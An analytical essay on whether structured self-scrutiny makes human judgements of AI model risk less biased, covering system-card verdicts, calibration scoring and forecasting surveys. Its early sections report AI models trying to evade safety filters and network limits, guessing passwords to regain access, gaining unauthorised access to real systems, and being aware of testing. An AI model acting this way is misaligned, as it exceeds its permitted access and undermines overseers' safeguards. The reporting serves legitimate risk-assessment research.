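# Does structured self-scrutiny make human judgements of AI model risk less biased?

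## What evaluators judge and what self-scrutiny asks of them

AI developers, outside testing organisations and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, then judge how risky each model is. The judgement is usually short, and may be a phrase such as "low risk", a probability, or a finding that the model stays below a threshold. An evaluator is a person at any of these organisations who makes such a judgement. Two evaluators can read the same results and disagree, so the judgement depends partly on who makes it.

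Structured self-scrutiny, one proposed remedy for bias, is a fixed set of questions that evaluators answer about their own assumptions, background or confidence before they settle a judgement. Its components are older than AI risk assessment. Social scientists write positionality statements describing how their own position may affect their research, and psychologists have long asked experimental participants to argue against their own first answers. Whether any of this makes judgements of AI models less biased is an empirical question.

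### From test results to a verdict

A verdict combines test results, a scenario of harm, assumptions that connect the two, and a judgement of what they add up to. All four appear in the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 on July 24.

The scenario concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts against what its developers and users intend. An organisation relies heavily on an AI system and gives it wide access to sensitive assets. The system can act on its own and hide what it does, and its actions make a later catastrophe more likely. The test results include those from an automated audit of behaviour, on which Opus 5 did better than earlier Claude models, and from two tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions,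 and more rarely tried to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In one case an early version lost its login to a service and guessed common passwords to get back in.

To reach a risk level from this, Anthropic's evaluators assumed that a model which breaks a rule to finish a user's task is not moving towards the scenario by doing so. They had noticed that the model was aware of being tested, but judged it unlikely that this had seriously distorted the results. Less explicitly, they relied on their monitoring to catch anything worse. They then judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", a model from April 2026.

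Most of that phrase predated Opus 5. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It argued that Opus 5 had not raised the risk, because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then the company's strongest model on general release, and seemed no worse aligned. Anthropic used the new tests to decide whether to change a label that earlier judgements had set.

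Evaluators make many such judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August to cover the company's models together, starts with a threat model, then presents eight claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment. The claims include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Each claim has its own evidence and its own rating, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", so an evaluator's leanings can enter at any of these judgements and affect the overall assessment.

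### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a different label from the one in the Opus 5 card two months earlier. Anthropic had already changed the label in the August report, as Axios reported on August 14 in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

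Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises a series of disclosures made in between. On July 30 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for a security test, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had let them onto the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access.

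The fullest explanation of the new wording is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. The company raised the label because the incidents had made it less certain, "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. That slightly oversimplifies the change, since the incidents were new evidence about how the models behave. But Anthropic's evaluators did choose the higher label while believing that their arguments likely still supported "very low".

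Claude Opus 5.5 probably carries the worse label because the evaluators changed how they account for uncertainty when choosing one. In July they based the label on their best estimate, and from August they added a margin for error. Test scores do not explain the change, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results of any so far on the automated behavioural audit. Both practices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which one was used, and neither the alignment section of the Opus 5 card nor its counterpart for Mythos 5.1 gives a probability for either label.

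### Bias, noise and expertise

Evaluators may change or dispute a verdict because of directional bias, noise, or differences in what they know. Directional bias is a consistent tendency to judge risk too high or too low. Noise is variation between judgements of the same case, with no consistent direction.

An example shows why the distinction between bias and noise matters. Suppose that harm follows in 10 of every 100 comparable cases. Five evaluators put the risk at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6%. They nearly agree, but all are too low, by 6 points on average. Five others say 1, 4, 10, 16 and 19%. Their average is exactly right, though four of them are off by at least 6 points. A group's mean squared error equals the square of its average error plus the variance of its answers, which gives 36 + 2 = 38 for the first group and 0 + 46.8 = 46.8 for the second. By this measure, the biased group is more accurate.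 A procedure that only brings evaluators into agreement can therefore remove noise and leave bias unchanged.

Expertise is harder to separate out, because a specialist who disagrees with everyone else may know something they don't. The Opus 5 card contains a difficult case of disagreement. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had placed below its threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. To argue that Opus 5 was the weaker of the two, Anthropic cited a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a closely related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in a single run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other, where it produced no output for the last eight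 hours. The evaluators concluded that Opus 5 gets stuck checking its own work and so cannot replace a scarce specialist.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi read the same runs and rejected the inference, arguing that no sensible user would let an expensive study sit idle for eight hours and that what matters is how much a skilled user can get out of the model. Neither side need be biased to disagree. They make different assumptions about whether an unattended run shows what an attended one would yield, and three runs cannot settle that question.

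### Where bias can enter

Evaluators' professional training determines which parts of a test report they can check and which they must take on trust. People who have spent years breaking into computer systems expect safeguards to fail, while those who have spent years in a laboratory expect experiments to fail. Surveys have measured differences between professions, but these differences alone do not show which profession is wrong.

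An employer can affect a judgement through its interests and through what its staff see every day. Opus 5 had passed the top human thresholds on all but two tasks in the automated suite, so Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience with the model when it decided that Opus 5 could not replace its researchers. thezvi objected that the tests had saturated and the company was going on "vibes". METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published its findings. METR suspected that Anthropic's technical staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they had put at around fourfold. Staff who overrate their tools make a model look closer to automating research, and therefore riskier. A commercial interest in releasing the model favours judging it less risky, so the direction of any resulting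 bias is not obvious.

Prior views can determine how much evidence evaluators collect. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants on Opus 5's biological risks, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. This may have been a reasonable way to save effort, but it also meant that an expectation about the result limited the testing that could have shown it was wrong.

The first number or label an evaluator sees can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. An evaluator asked whether a new model changes an existing risk verdict of "very low" starts from that verdict, and may keep the old wording for that reason as well as on its merits.

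Wording matters too. "Fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs" is the same rate as "up to 100 in every million", but readers may react to them differently. The harm being judged can also vary, from "significantly harmful outcomes" in the Opus 5 verdict to "catastrophic harm" in the Opus 5.5 verdict. Anthropic may well mean the same thing by both, but an evaluator who took the words literally would be judging two different events. The risk labels are also easy to confuse. Anthropic (2026) recorded on June 25, in the changelog of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that it had corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

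### A five-step form

Evaluators can scrutinise their reasons, their background or their confidence. They can examine their reasons by listing the assumptions behind a judgement and what would show each one to be false (an assumption check), or by writing down why their first answer may be wrong (considering the opposite). They can examine their background by writing a statement that covers their training, employer, interests and prior views. They can examine their confidence by asking whether the range they have given is wide enough to reflect what they don't know. The form below combines all three for illustration. The elicitation procedures that organisations actually use differ from it and from one another.

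1. State your background, including anything that would make one answer more comfortable than another.
2. List the assumptions that the judgement needs, each with an observation that would refute it.
3. Make a first estimate, as a probability with a range.
4. Write the best reasons why that estimate is wrong.
5. Revise the estimate and the range, or keep them and say why.

Evaluators list their assumptions before choosing a number because otherwise they might list only the ones that support it. Writing down the first estimate also lets anyone check later whether the fourth step changed anything.

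In an invented case, a security engineer and a biologist receive the same test report on an AI model. The model answered 60% of a set of virology troubleshooting questions, on which specialists averaged 22%, and its safety filter blocked 98% of dangerous requests. Both evaluators must consider a determined science graduate with no virology experience who spends a year trying to produce a known pathogen, and estimate the chance that the model gets this person past a step where they would otherwise have failed. Each evaluator multiplies the probability that the graduate gets dangerous answers past the filter by the probability that those answers make the difference between failure and success in the laboratory.

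| Step | Security engineer | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Background | Ten years of breaking into systems for clients; no laboratory training; employer sells tests to the developer | Runs a virology laboratory; has never attacked a filter; has argued in public that fears of AI-assisted pathogens are exaggerated |
| 2. Main assumption | Good answers on the question set mean success at the bench. Refuted if novices with the model do no better in a supervised laboratory | The filter stops a determined user. Refuted if repeated or reworded requests get through |
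| 3. First estimate | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% (range 20–60%) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% (range 0–3%) |
| 4. Reason against | "I do not know how often a correct protocol fails in untrained hands." | "The 98% is per request, and nobody stops after one." |
| 5. Revision | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% (range 5–40%) | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% (range 1–20%) |

The biologist's correction is partly arithmetic. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through in 50 requests would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The engineer had known from the start that repeated requests make it more likely that one gets past a filter, but had been guessing about the laboratory work.

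The gap between them falls from 39 points to 10. The biologist's range widens from 3 points to 19, while the engineer's moves down and narrows slightly, from 40 points to 35. If they had pooled their knowledge, using the engineer's figure for the filter and the biologist's for the laboratory, the answer would have been 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The form does not give either of them the other's expertise. At best it shows where an estimate rests on a guess, and a ten-minute conversation might have done as much. The smaller gap also doesn't prove that the answers improved. If the true figure is 1%, the biologist was right the first time and the form did harm. The biologist kept the laboratory figure at 0.1, which may reflect hard-won knowledge or loyalty to a public position, and the background statement records that question without answering it.

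### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the form corrects evaluators' estimates. If so, over many cases with known outcomes, the revised estimates should be closer to the truth than the first ones. They should also be more accurate than those of evaluators who spent the same time rereading the test report, since otherwise the benefit may come from extra thought of any kind.

The form may also fail to improve judgements. The engineer may write a sensible objection in step four and still keep the estimate at 40%, or estimates may change without becoming more accurate. People can fill in the form without reconsidering their judgement, and they may be unaware of some of their biases, so even an honest background statement would leave those out.

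The remaining hypothesis is that the form only makes evaluators more confident. The biologist declares the public stance, raises an objection, finds a reply to it and keeps the estimate of 1%, but with a narrower range. The estimate is no better, but colleagues may trust it more because the file that comes with it looks careful. This would be worse than no effect, because a decision-maker would give extra weight to a judgement that had not improved.

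To tell the three apart, researchers need estimates and ranges from before and after the exercise, a comparison group, and outcomes to score them against. No such outcomes are available for catastrophic harm from AI, so a test of the form has to use questions whose answers will become known, or cases where a researcher already knows the answer.

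## How calibration is measured

An evaluator is well calibrated if the events to which they give a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A single judgement cannot show this, because the event either happens or doesn't, so researchers have to score many judgements together. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major metrics for machine-learning systems, many of which also work for people. A few are enough to assess self-scrutiny, though none is reliable on its own.

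### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome. For N forecasts, where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Some older papers add up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score.

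Evaluators cannot expect to improve their score by misreporting what they believe. If an event has a true probability q and the evaluator states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. An evaluator who believes the probability is 20% should expect a worse score from saying 10% to look decisive or 30% to look careful.

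Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k has nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, and the event happens in a proportion oₖ of them. The proportion over all forecasts is ō. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

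reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability measures calibration error, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination. It is high when the event happens often in some groups and rarely in others, and zero when a forecaster gives every case the same probability. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the score of someone who always states the overall rate. Forecasts therefore beat that strategy only if their resolution exceeds their reliability term.

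In an artificial example in Siegert's paper, six kinds of event are equally common, with true probabilities of 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55%. A forecaster states the first five probabilities exactly but treats the last kind of event as certain. Reliability is then 0.034 and resolution is 0.029, so someone who knew only the average and said 30% every time would score better.

### One hundred calls

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about whether AI models will pass a capability test and states a confidence in each answer. The evaluator is 90% confident in 50 of the answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confident in the other 50, of which 30 are right. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The 90% predictions contribute 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.5 and the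 60% predictions contribute 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12.0, so the Brier score is 24.5/100 = 0.245.

Two cruder measures are common as well. Expected calibration error takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages over the groups by size. Confidence minus accuracy compares the two overall averages:

expected calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ |pₖ − oₖ|

confidence minus accuracy = mean confidence − proportion of answers that are right

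The evaluator then goes through structured self-scrutiny, keeps all 100 answers and changes only the confidence ratings. In version (a), the evaluator lowers the 90% ratings to 70%. In version (b), they raise the 90% ratings to 95% and the 60% ratings to 75%. In version (c), they set every rating to 65%.

| Version | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Confidence minus accuracy |
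|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2450 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| (a) 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2250 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) 95% and 75% | 0.0425 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2675 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| (c) all 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 |

(a) and (c) have perfect scores on both calibration measures. In (c), however, the evaluator no longer indicates which judgements are more likely to be right, so a manager who wanted to recheck the least certain half would not know which ones to choose. One fault Lane lists in expected calibration error is that assigning the overall rate to every case earns a perfect score. The Brier score is better for (a) than for (c), but only by 0.0025, and it is much better for (c) than for the original. A study that reported only calibration would show a perfect result for an evaluator who had stopped distinguishing between cases.

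Even the small amount of discrimination in the table may be luck, because chance can easily produce a difference like the one between 35 right out of 50 and 30 right out of 50. Siegert reports that the usual estimates of reliability and resolution are both too high in small samples, and gives Ferro and Fricker's correction. Applying it to the 100 calls cuts resolution from 0.0025 to 0.0002.

Confidence minus accuracy hides errors that cancel out. If 70% of the 90% calls and 80% of the 60% calls had been right, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, for a difference of zero, while the expected calibration error would be 0.20. People tend to state round numbers, which group their forecasts naturally. When they don't, the analyst must sort nearby values into bins, and the expected calibration error depends on where the bins start and end. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*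 (2026) reports that no method can estimate the underlying quantity consistently without further assumptions. Lane adds that the expected calibration error tends to fall as the sample grows, even if calibration stays the same, so a small group of evaluators tends to look worse than an equally calibrated large one.

A worse fault for catastrophic risk is that expected calibration error barely reflects mistakes about tiny probabilities. If an evaluator says 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time, the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected calibration error is only 0.009. The Brier score is no stricter, since calling a 1% event impossible raises the expected score by only 0.0001. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, penalises that mistake without limit, so one mislabelled outcome can outweigh all the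 other data.

Discrimination is also easy to misread. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time gets the highest possible resolution, and only the reliability term shows the error. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the person is very overconfident. They also argue that researchers must account for skill at the task when they judge this ability, because people who know more have more to go on when they rate their own answers. If a biologist's confidence tracks accuracy better than an engineer's on virology questions, the difference may reflect knowledge of virology rather than self-knowledge.

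### Direction and range

Confidence in an answer does not show whether an evaluator overestimates or underestimates models. If the evaluator in the example had answered "will not pass" on all 100 calls, the implied probabilities of passing would be 10% and 40%, which average 25%. The 35 wrong answers mean that 35% of the models passed, so the evaluator underestimated them by 10 points. If every answer had instead been "will pass", the average forecast would be 75%. In that case 65% of the models passed, so the evaluator overestimated them by 10 points. The first evaluator is too relaxed about what models can do and the second is too alarmed, but both have a Brier score of 0.245 and are overconfident by 10 points.

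To tell them apart, researchers need the probability of the event itself and not the confidence in an answer:

signed error = mean forecast − observed rate

A positive signed error means that the evaluator expected too many events, and a negative one means too few. The Brier score barely reflects this error. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes another way to split the score, due to Yates, in which one term is the square of the signed error. In the example, that term is 0.01 out of 0.245. An evaluator who underrates cyber risk and overrates biological risk can have an average signed error of zero, so researchers should report it separately for each kind of risk.

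For quantities, such as a model's score on a test, evaluators state a range instead of a probability. The interval hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value:

hit rate = (number of intervals that contain the true value) / N

A set of 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Experts' intervals usually contain it less often than they claim. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. Researchers also have to report the width of the intervals, because an evaluator could score exactly 90% by giving 90 intervals from zero to infinity and ten so narrow that they miss.

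Hit rates also need a value that someone eventually observes. The security engineer in the earlier example finally estimated a 16% chance that a model would get a graduate past a laboratory step, with a range of 5 to 40%. Nobody will observe the true probability for that graduate, so nobody can score the range as a hit or a miss. If the engineer had instead given a range for the share of 200 graduates who would succeed in a supervised trial, the trial could have shown whether the range was a hit.

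### Harm that is rare, distant or prevented

Even a long record without a catastrophe barely helps these formulas distinguish between evaluators. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a model at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of 100 model-years without a catastrophe is 37% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, so such a record favours the second by a factor of only about 2.5.

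Prevention makes calibration even harder to measure, because a warning that leads to better safeguards can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Falconer and colleagues discuss the related case of a company that wants to know the probability that its security system will fail. A breach gives a single observation, and the company then changes the system, so the old judgement describes a system that no longer exists. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) put the general problem to a workshop of 22 experts, which is that nobody can validate a risk model without observing the outcomes it is meant to help avoid. The workshop identified partial approaches but did not resolve the problem.

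The most direct substitute is a question about AI that resolves soon, such as whether a model will pass a given test by December, or how much a model helps novices in a controlled trial. Jackson and colleagues recommend using such trials to check single components of a risk estimate. A laboratory study could test the biologist's figure of 10% for the bench work even if nobody can test the estimate for a real attack. These questions don't show whether skill at them carries over to catastrophes. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* attributes the good record of weather forecasters partly to constant feedback and a reasonably predictable task. An evaluator who gets feedback on benchmark results every few weeks may become well calibrated on them but remain badly wrong about a kind of event that has never happened.

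### Cooke's classical model

Researchers can measure calibration without waiting for outcomes by asking questions whose answers are already known. The best-known procedure for this is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis. Experts first judge a set of "seed" quantities whose values the analyst knows and they don't, then judge the quantities of interest. For each seed, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the scale into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is well calibrated.

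Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas for its two scores. For the calibration score, let sₖ be the share of N true values that land in bin k and pₖ the share that should:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

calibration score = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds T

The score is a p-value, near 1 when the true values fall into the expert's bins in the expected proportions and near 0 when a calibrated expert would hardly ever produce such a pattern. With 20 seeds, an expert whose bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values scores 1. An overconfident expert whose bins contain 4, 6, 6 and 4 has T = 12.4 and scores 0.006. A third expert, whose bins contain 1, 3, 15 and 1, has a hit rate of 90%, as claimed, but scores only 0.03 because 16 of the 20 true values lie above the expert's median.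 The calibration score thus detects a directional bias that the hit rate misses, although the analyst has to look at the bins to see its direction.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. For each seed, the analyst sets a background range wide enough to hold every expert's numbers and the truth, plus 10% on each side. If rₖ is the fraction of that range that an expert's bin k covers, the score for one seed is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), and the analyst averages this over the seeds. An expert's weight in the final pooled estimate is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, but is zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off, however narrow the expert's ranges are.

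Specialists disagree about how well performance weighting works. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies and found that weighting experts by performance beat equal weights in all but one. That comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result, a weakness that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises in earlier work on the method. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on some seed questions and scored them on others, performance weighting did less well. Bolger and Rowe questioned the case for such weighting in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) objected that they had left out extensive public performance data.

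The method has two further problems as a test of self-scrutiny. Critics whom Calleo cites point out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert might score better by reporting something other than their real beliefs. The score also depends on the number of seed questions. With ten instead of 20 and the same proportions, the overconfident expert above would score 0.10, which looks much better.

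The formula also assumes that seeds are independent, but seeds about AI models seldom would be. If a new model turns out much stronger than anyone expected, evaluators will err in the same direction on every question about its test scores. In Calleo's simulations of related seeds, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social-science studies, sets of 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An evaluator can therefore look badly calibrated because of one surprise that affects many seeds. Good seeds would be predictions rather than questions about the past, and would come from the same field as the real question. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) takes this preference from earlier work. Even perfect seeds would show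 only how an evaluator handles questions that have answers.

### Consistency and agreement

Some checks can be done without knowing outcomes. A coherence check tests whether a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. For example, the risk of a successful attack using a model cannot exceed the risk of any attack using it, and the risk over ten years cannot be lower than the risk over five. Jackson and colleagues propose related tests for risk models, such as whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. They note that passing such tests does not make a risk model accurate. An evaluator's probabilities of harm could all be divided by ten, for instance, and still be coherent.

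Repeat judgements measure noise within one person. Researchers show an evaluator the same case twice, some weeks apart, with the details disguised. If the random errors on the two occasions are independent, half the average squared difference between the answers estimates the noise variance. An evaluator whose paired answers typically differ by 6 percentage points, such as 4% and 10%, has a noise variance of 18 squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Someone who says 2% both times has no measurable noise but may still be wrong by a factor of five. Self-scrutiny could also artificially lower the measured noise, because people who have written out their reasons are more likely to remember them.

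Evaluators can also predict other people's forecasts, for example the median answer of a panel that has yet to report. These predictions can be scored within days, even if forecasts of the risk itself never can be, and evaluators who don't know how informed opinion is distributed will score poorly. But the scores measure knowledge of opinion rather than of the risk. If the whole panel underrates a danger, an evaluator who makes the same mistake can score well by giving their own estimate, while one who sees the danger clearly must also predict the panel's mistake.

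The same objection applies to treating agreement among evaluators as a sign of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when risk models built on different assumptions give similar estimates. This is reasonable to the extent that the assumptions really differ. If each evaluator's random errors have variance σ², and any two evaluators' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k evaluators has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With ρ = 0.5, asking ten people instead of one removes 45% of the variance, and adding more people can never remove more than half. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the evaluators share. Group procedures such as Delphi and IDEA let experts revise their estimates after seeing those of others, so some of the final agreement comes from the procedure itself.

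Jackson and colleagues also suggest that agreement on the ranking of options may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. Such agreement helps a developer choose between two safeguards, but an evaluator deciding whether a model falls under "low" or "very low" needs to know the absolute level of risk.

### A trial that could separate bias from confidence

Researchers could use a randomised trial to settle whether structured self-scrutiny reduces bias or only raises confidence. They would recruit people who evaluate AI models and randomly assign them either to use the form or to spend the same amount of time rereading the test report. The control group must also be allowed to revise its estimates. Both groups would estimate the probability that each model passes a test, so that researchers could calculate signed error, and would give 90% intervals for some quantities. Researchers could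 score the answers immediately by using test results that exist but are not yet public.

Every participant would give an estimate before the task and another after it. The first estimate on the five-step form comes at step three, so the trial would need to add one before step one. Committing to a number that early might make people reluctant to revise it. A third group that uses the form without the early estimate would show whether this happens.

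If self-scrutiny reduces directional bias, signed error should move further towards zero in the group with the form than in the control group, and the form group's Brier score should improve. If it only raises confidence, stated confidence should rise and intervals should narrow while the Brier score stays the same or worsens, as in version (b) of the 100 calls. In version (c), calibration would improve but resolution would fall. The researchers should name their main measure in advance, because anyone choosing from 82 metrics afterwards will probably find one that improved.

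Suppose that, in the 100-call example, the form achieves version (a), an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score, and the control task changes nothing on average. The change in squared error on a single call has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Each group then needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.13² / 0.02² judgements, or roughly 675, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That makes about 1,350 judgements in all. Without the estimates from before the task, the total would be about 3,700, because differences between easy and hard questions would make the effect harder to detect. The lower total is close to a figure from Bolger and Rowe, cited by Williams and colleagues. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements and that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated.

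These figures are too low because they assume that every judgement is independent. If each person makes 20 judgements, and the changes within one person have a correlation of 0.05 to 0.10, the trial needs 1.95 to 2.9 times as many judgements, or about 2,600 to 3,900 from 130 to 200 evaluators. If the form helps only half of the evaluators, the average improvement falls to 0.01 and both numbers rise about fourfold, because the formula divides by the square of the improvement.

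Measuring directional bias also requires many different questions. Estimating the pass rate to within 5 points either way takes nearly 400 distinct outcomes, however many people answer. At 15 minutes per judgement, even the smaller version would take about 650 hours of specialists' time. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) give similar reasons why there are few good tests of methods for eliciting expert judgement: the tests need real experts, and many of them, because people differ so much.

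A change in confidence is much easier to detect than a change in accuracy. If individual revisions vary by about 15 points, about 35 judgements per group would be enough to detect a 10-point rise in stated confidence, and researchers would not need to know any outcomes. Small experiments can therefore show whether self-scrutiny changes people's confidence long before they can show whether it makes them more accurate.

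## Forecasts and surveys of AI risk

A person's background predicts how risky they think AI is. It is harder to tell whether background also predicts error, because that can only be checked on questions whose answers are now known. Much of the evidence on both comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks the same questions of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Most of its questions are about AI in general, so the results only partly apply to people who evaluate individual models.

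### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, roughly half experts and half superforecasters, forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and answered many shorter-run questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group to debate again and submit new forecasts. In a fourth stage, everyone could revise their forecasts one last time. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

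In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Measured in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but their nuclear estimates still differed greatly as a ratio. A reader's comment on the announcement puts the estimates of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters, a difference of about half a percentage point but a factor of about seven.

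Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. A person's estimate for AI therefore probably reflects their general view of how dangerous the world is, as well as what they know about AI.

The debates changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for confirming evidence when no result is likely to prove them wrong soon. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern could also arise without bias, since anyone who expects the danger to come from much more powerful systems would forecast the same way. But the same people also overestimated how much AI risk other participants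 saw, which is harder to explain without bias.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime, and another doubted that written threads could handle such complex topics. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a participant who thought that superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and who could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

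The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, but nobody tested this.

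The format of a question can affect the answer more than the respondent's profession does. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, the estimates would still differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

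### Beliefs behind the numbers

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

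These beliefs varied by profession. When asked whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. However, the safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the same fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

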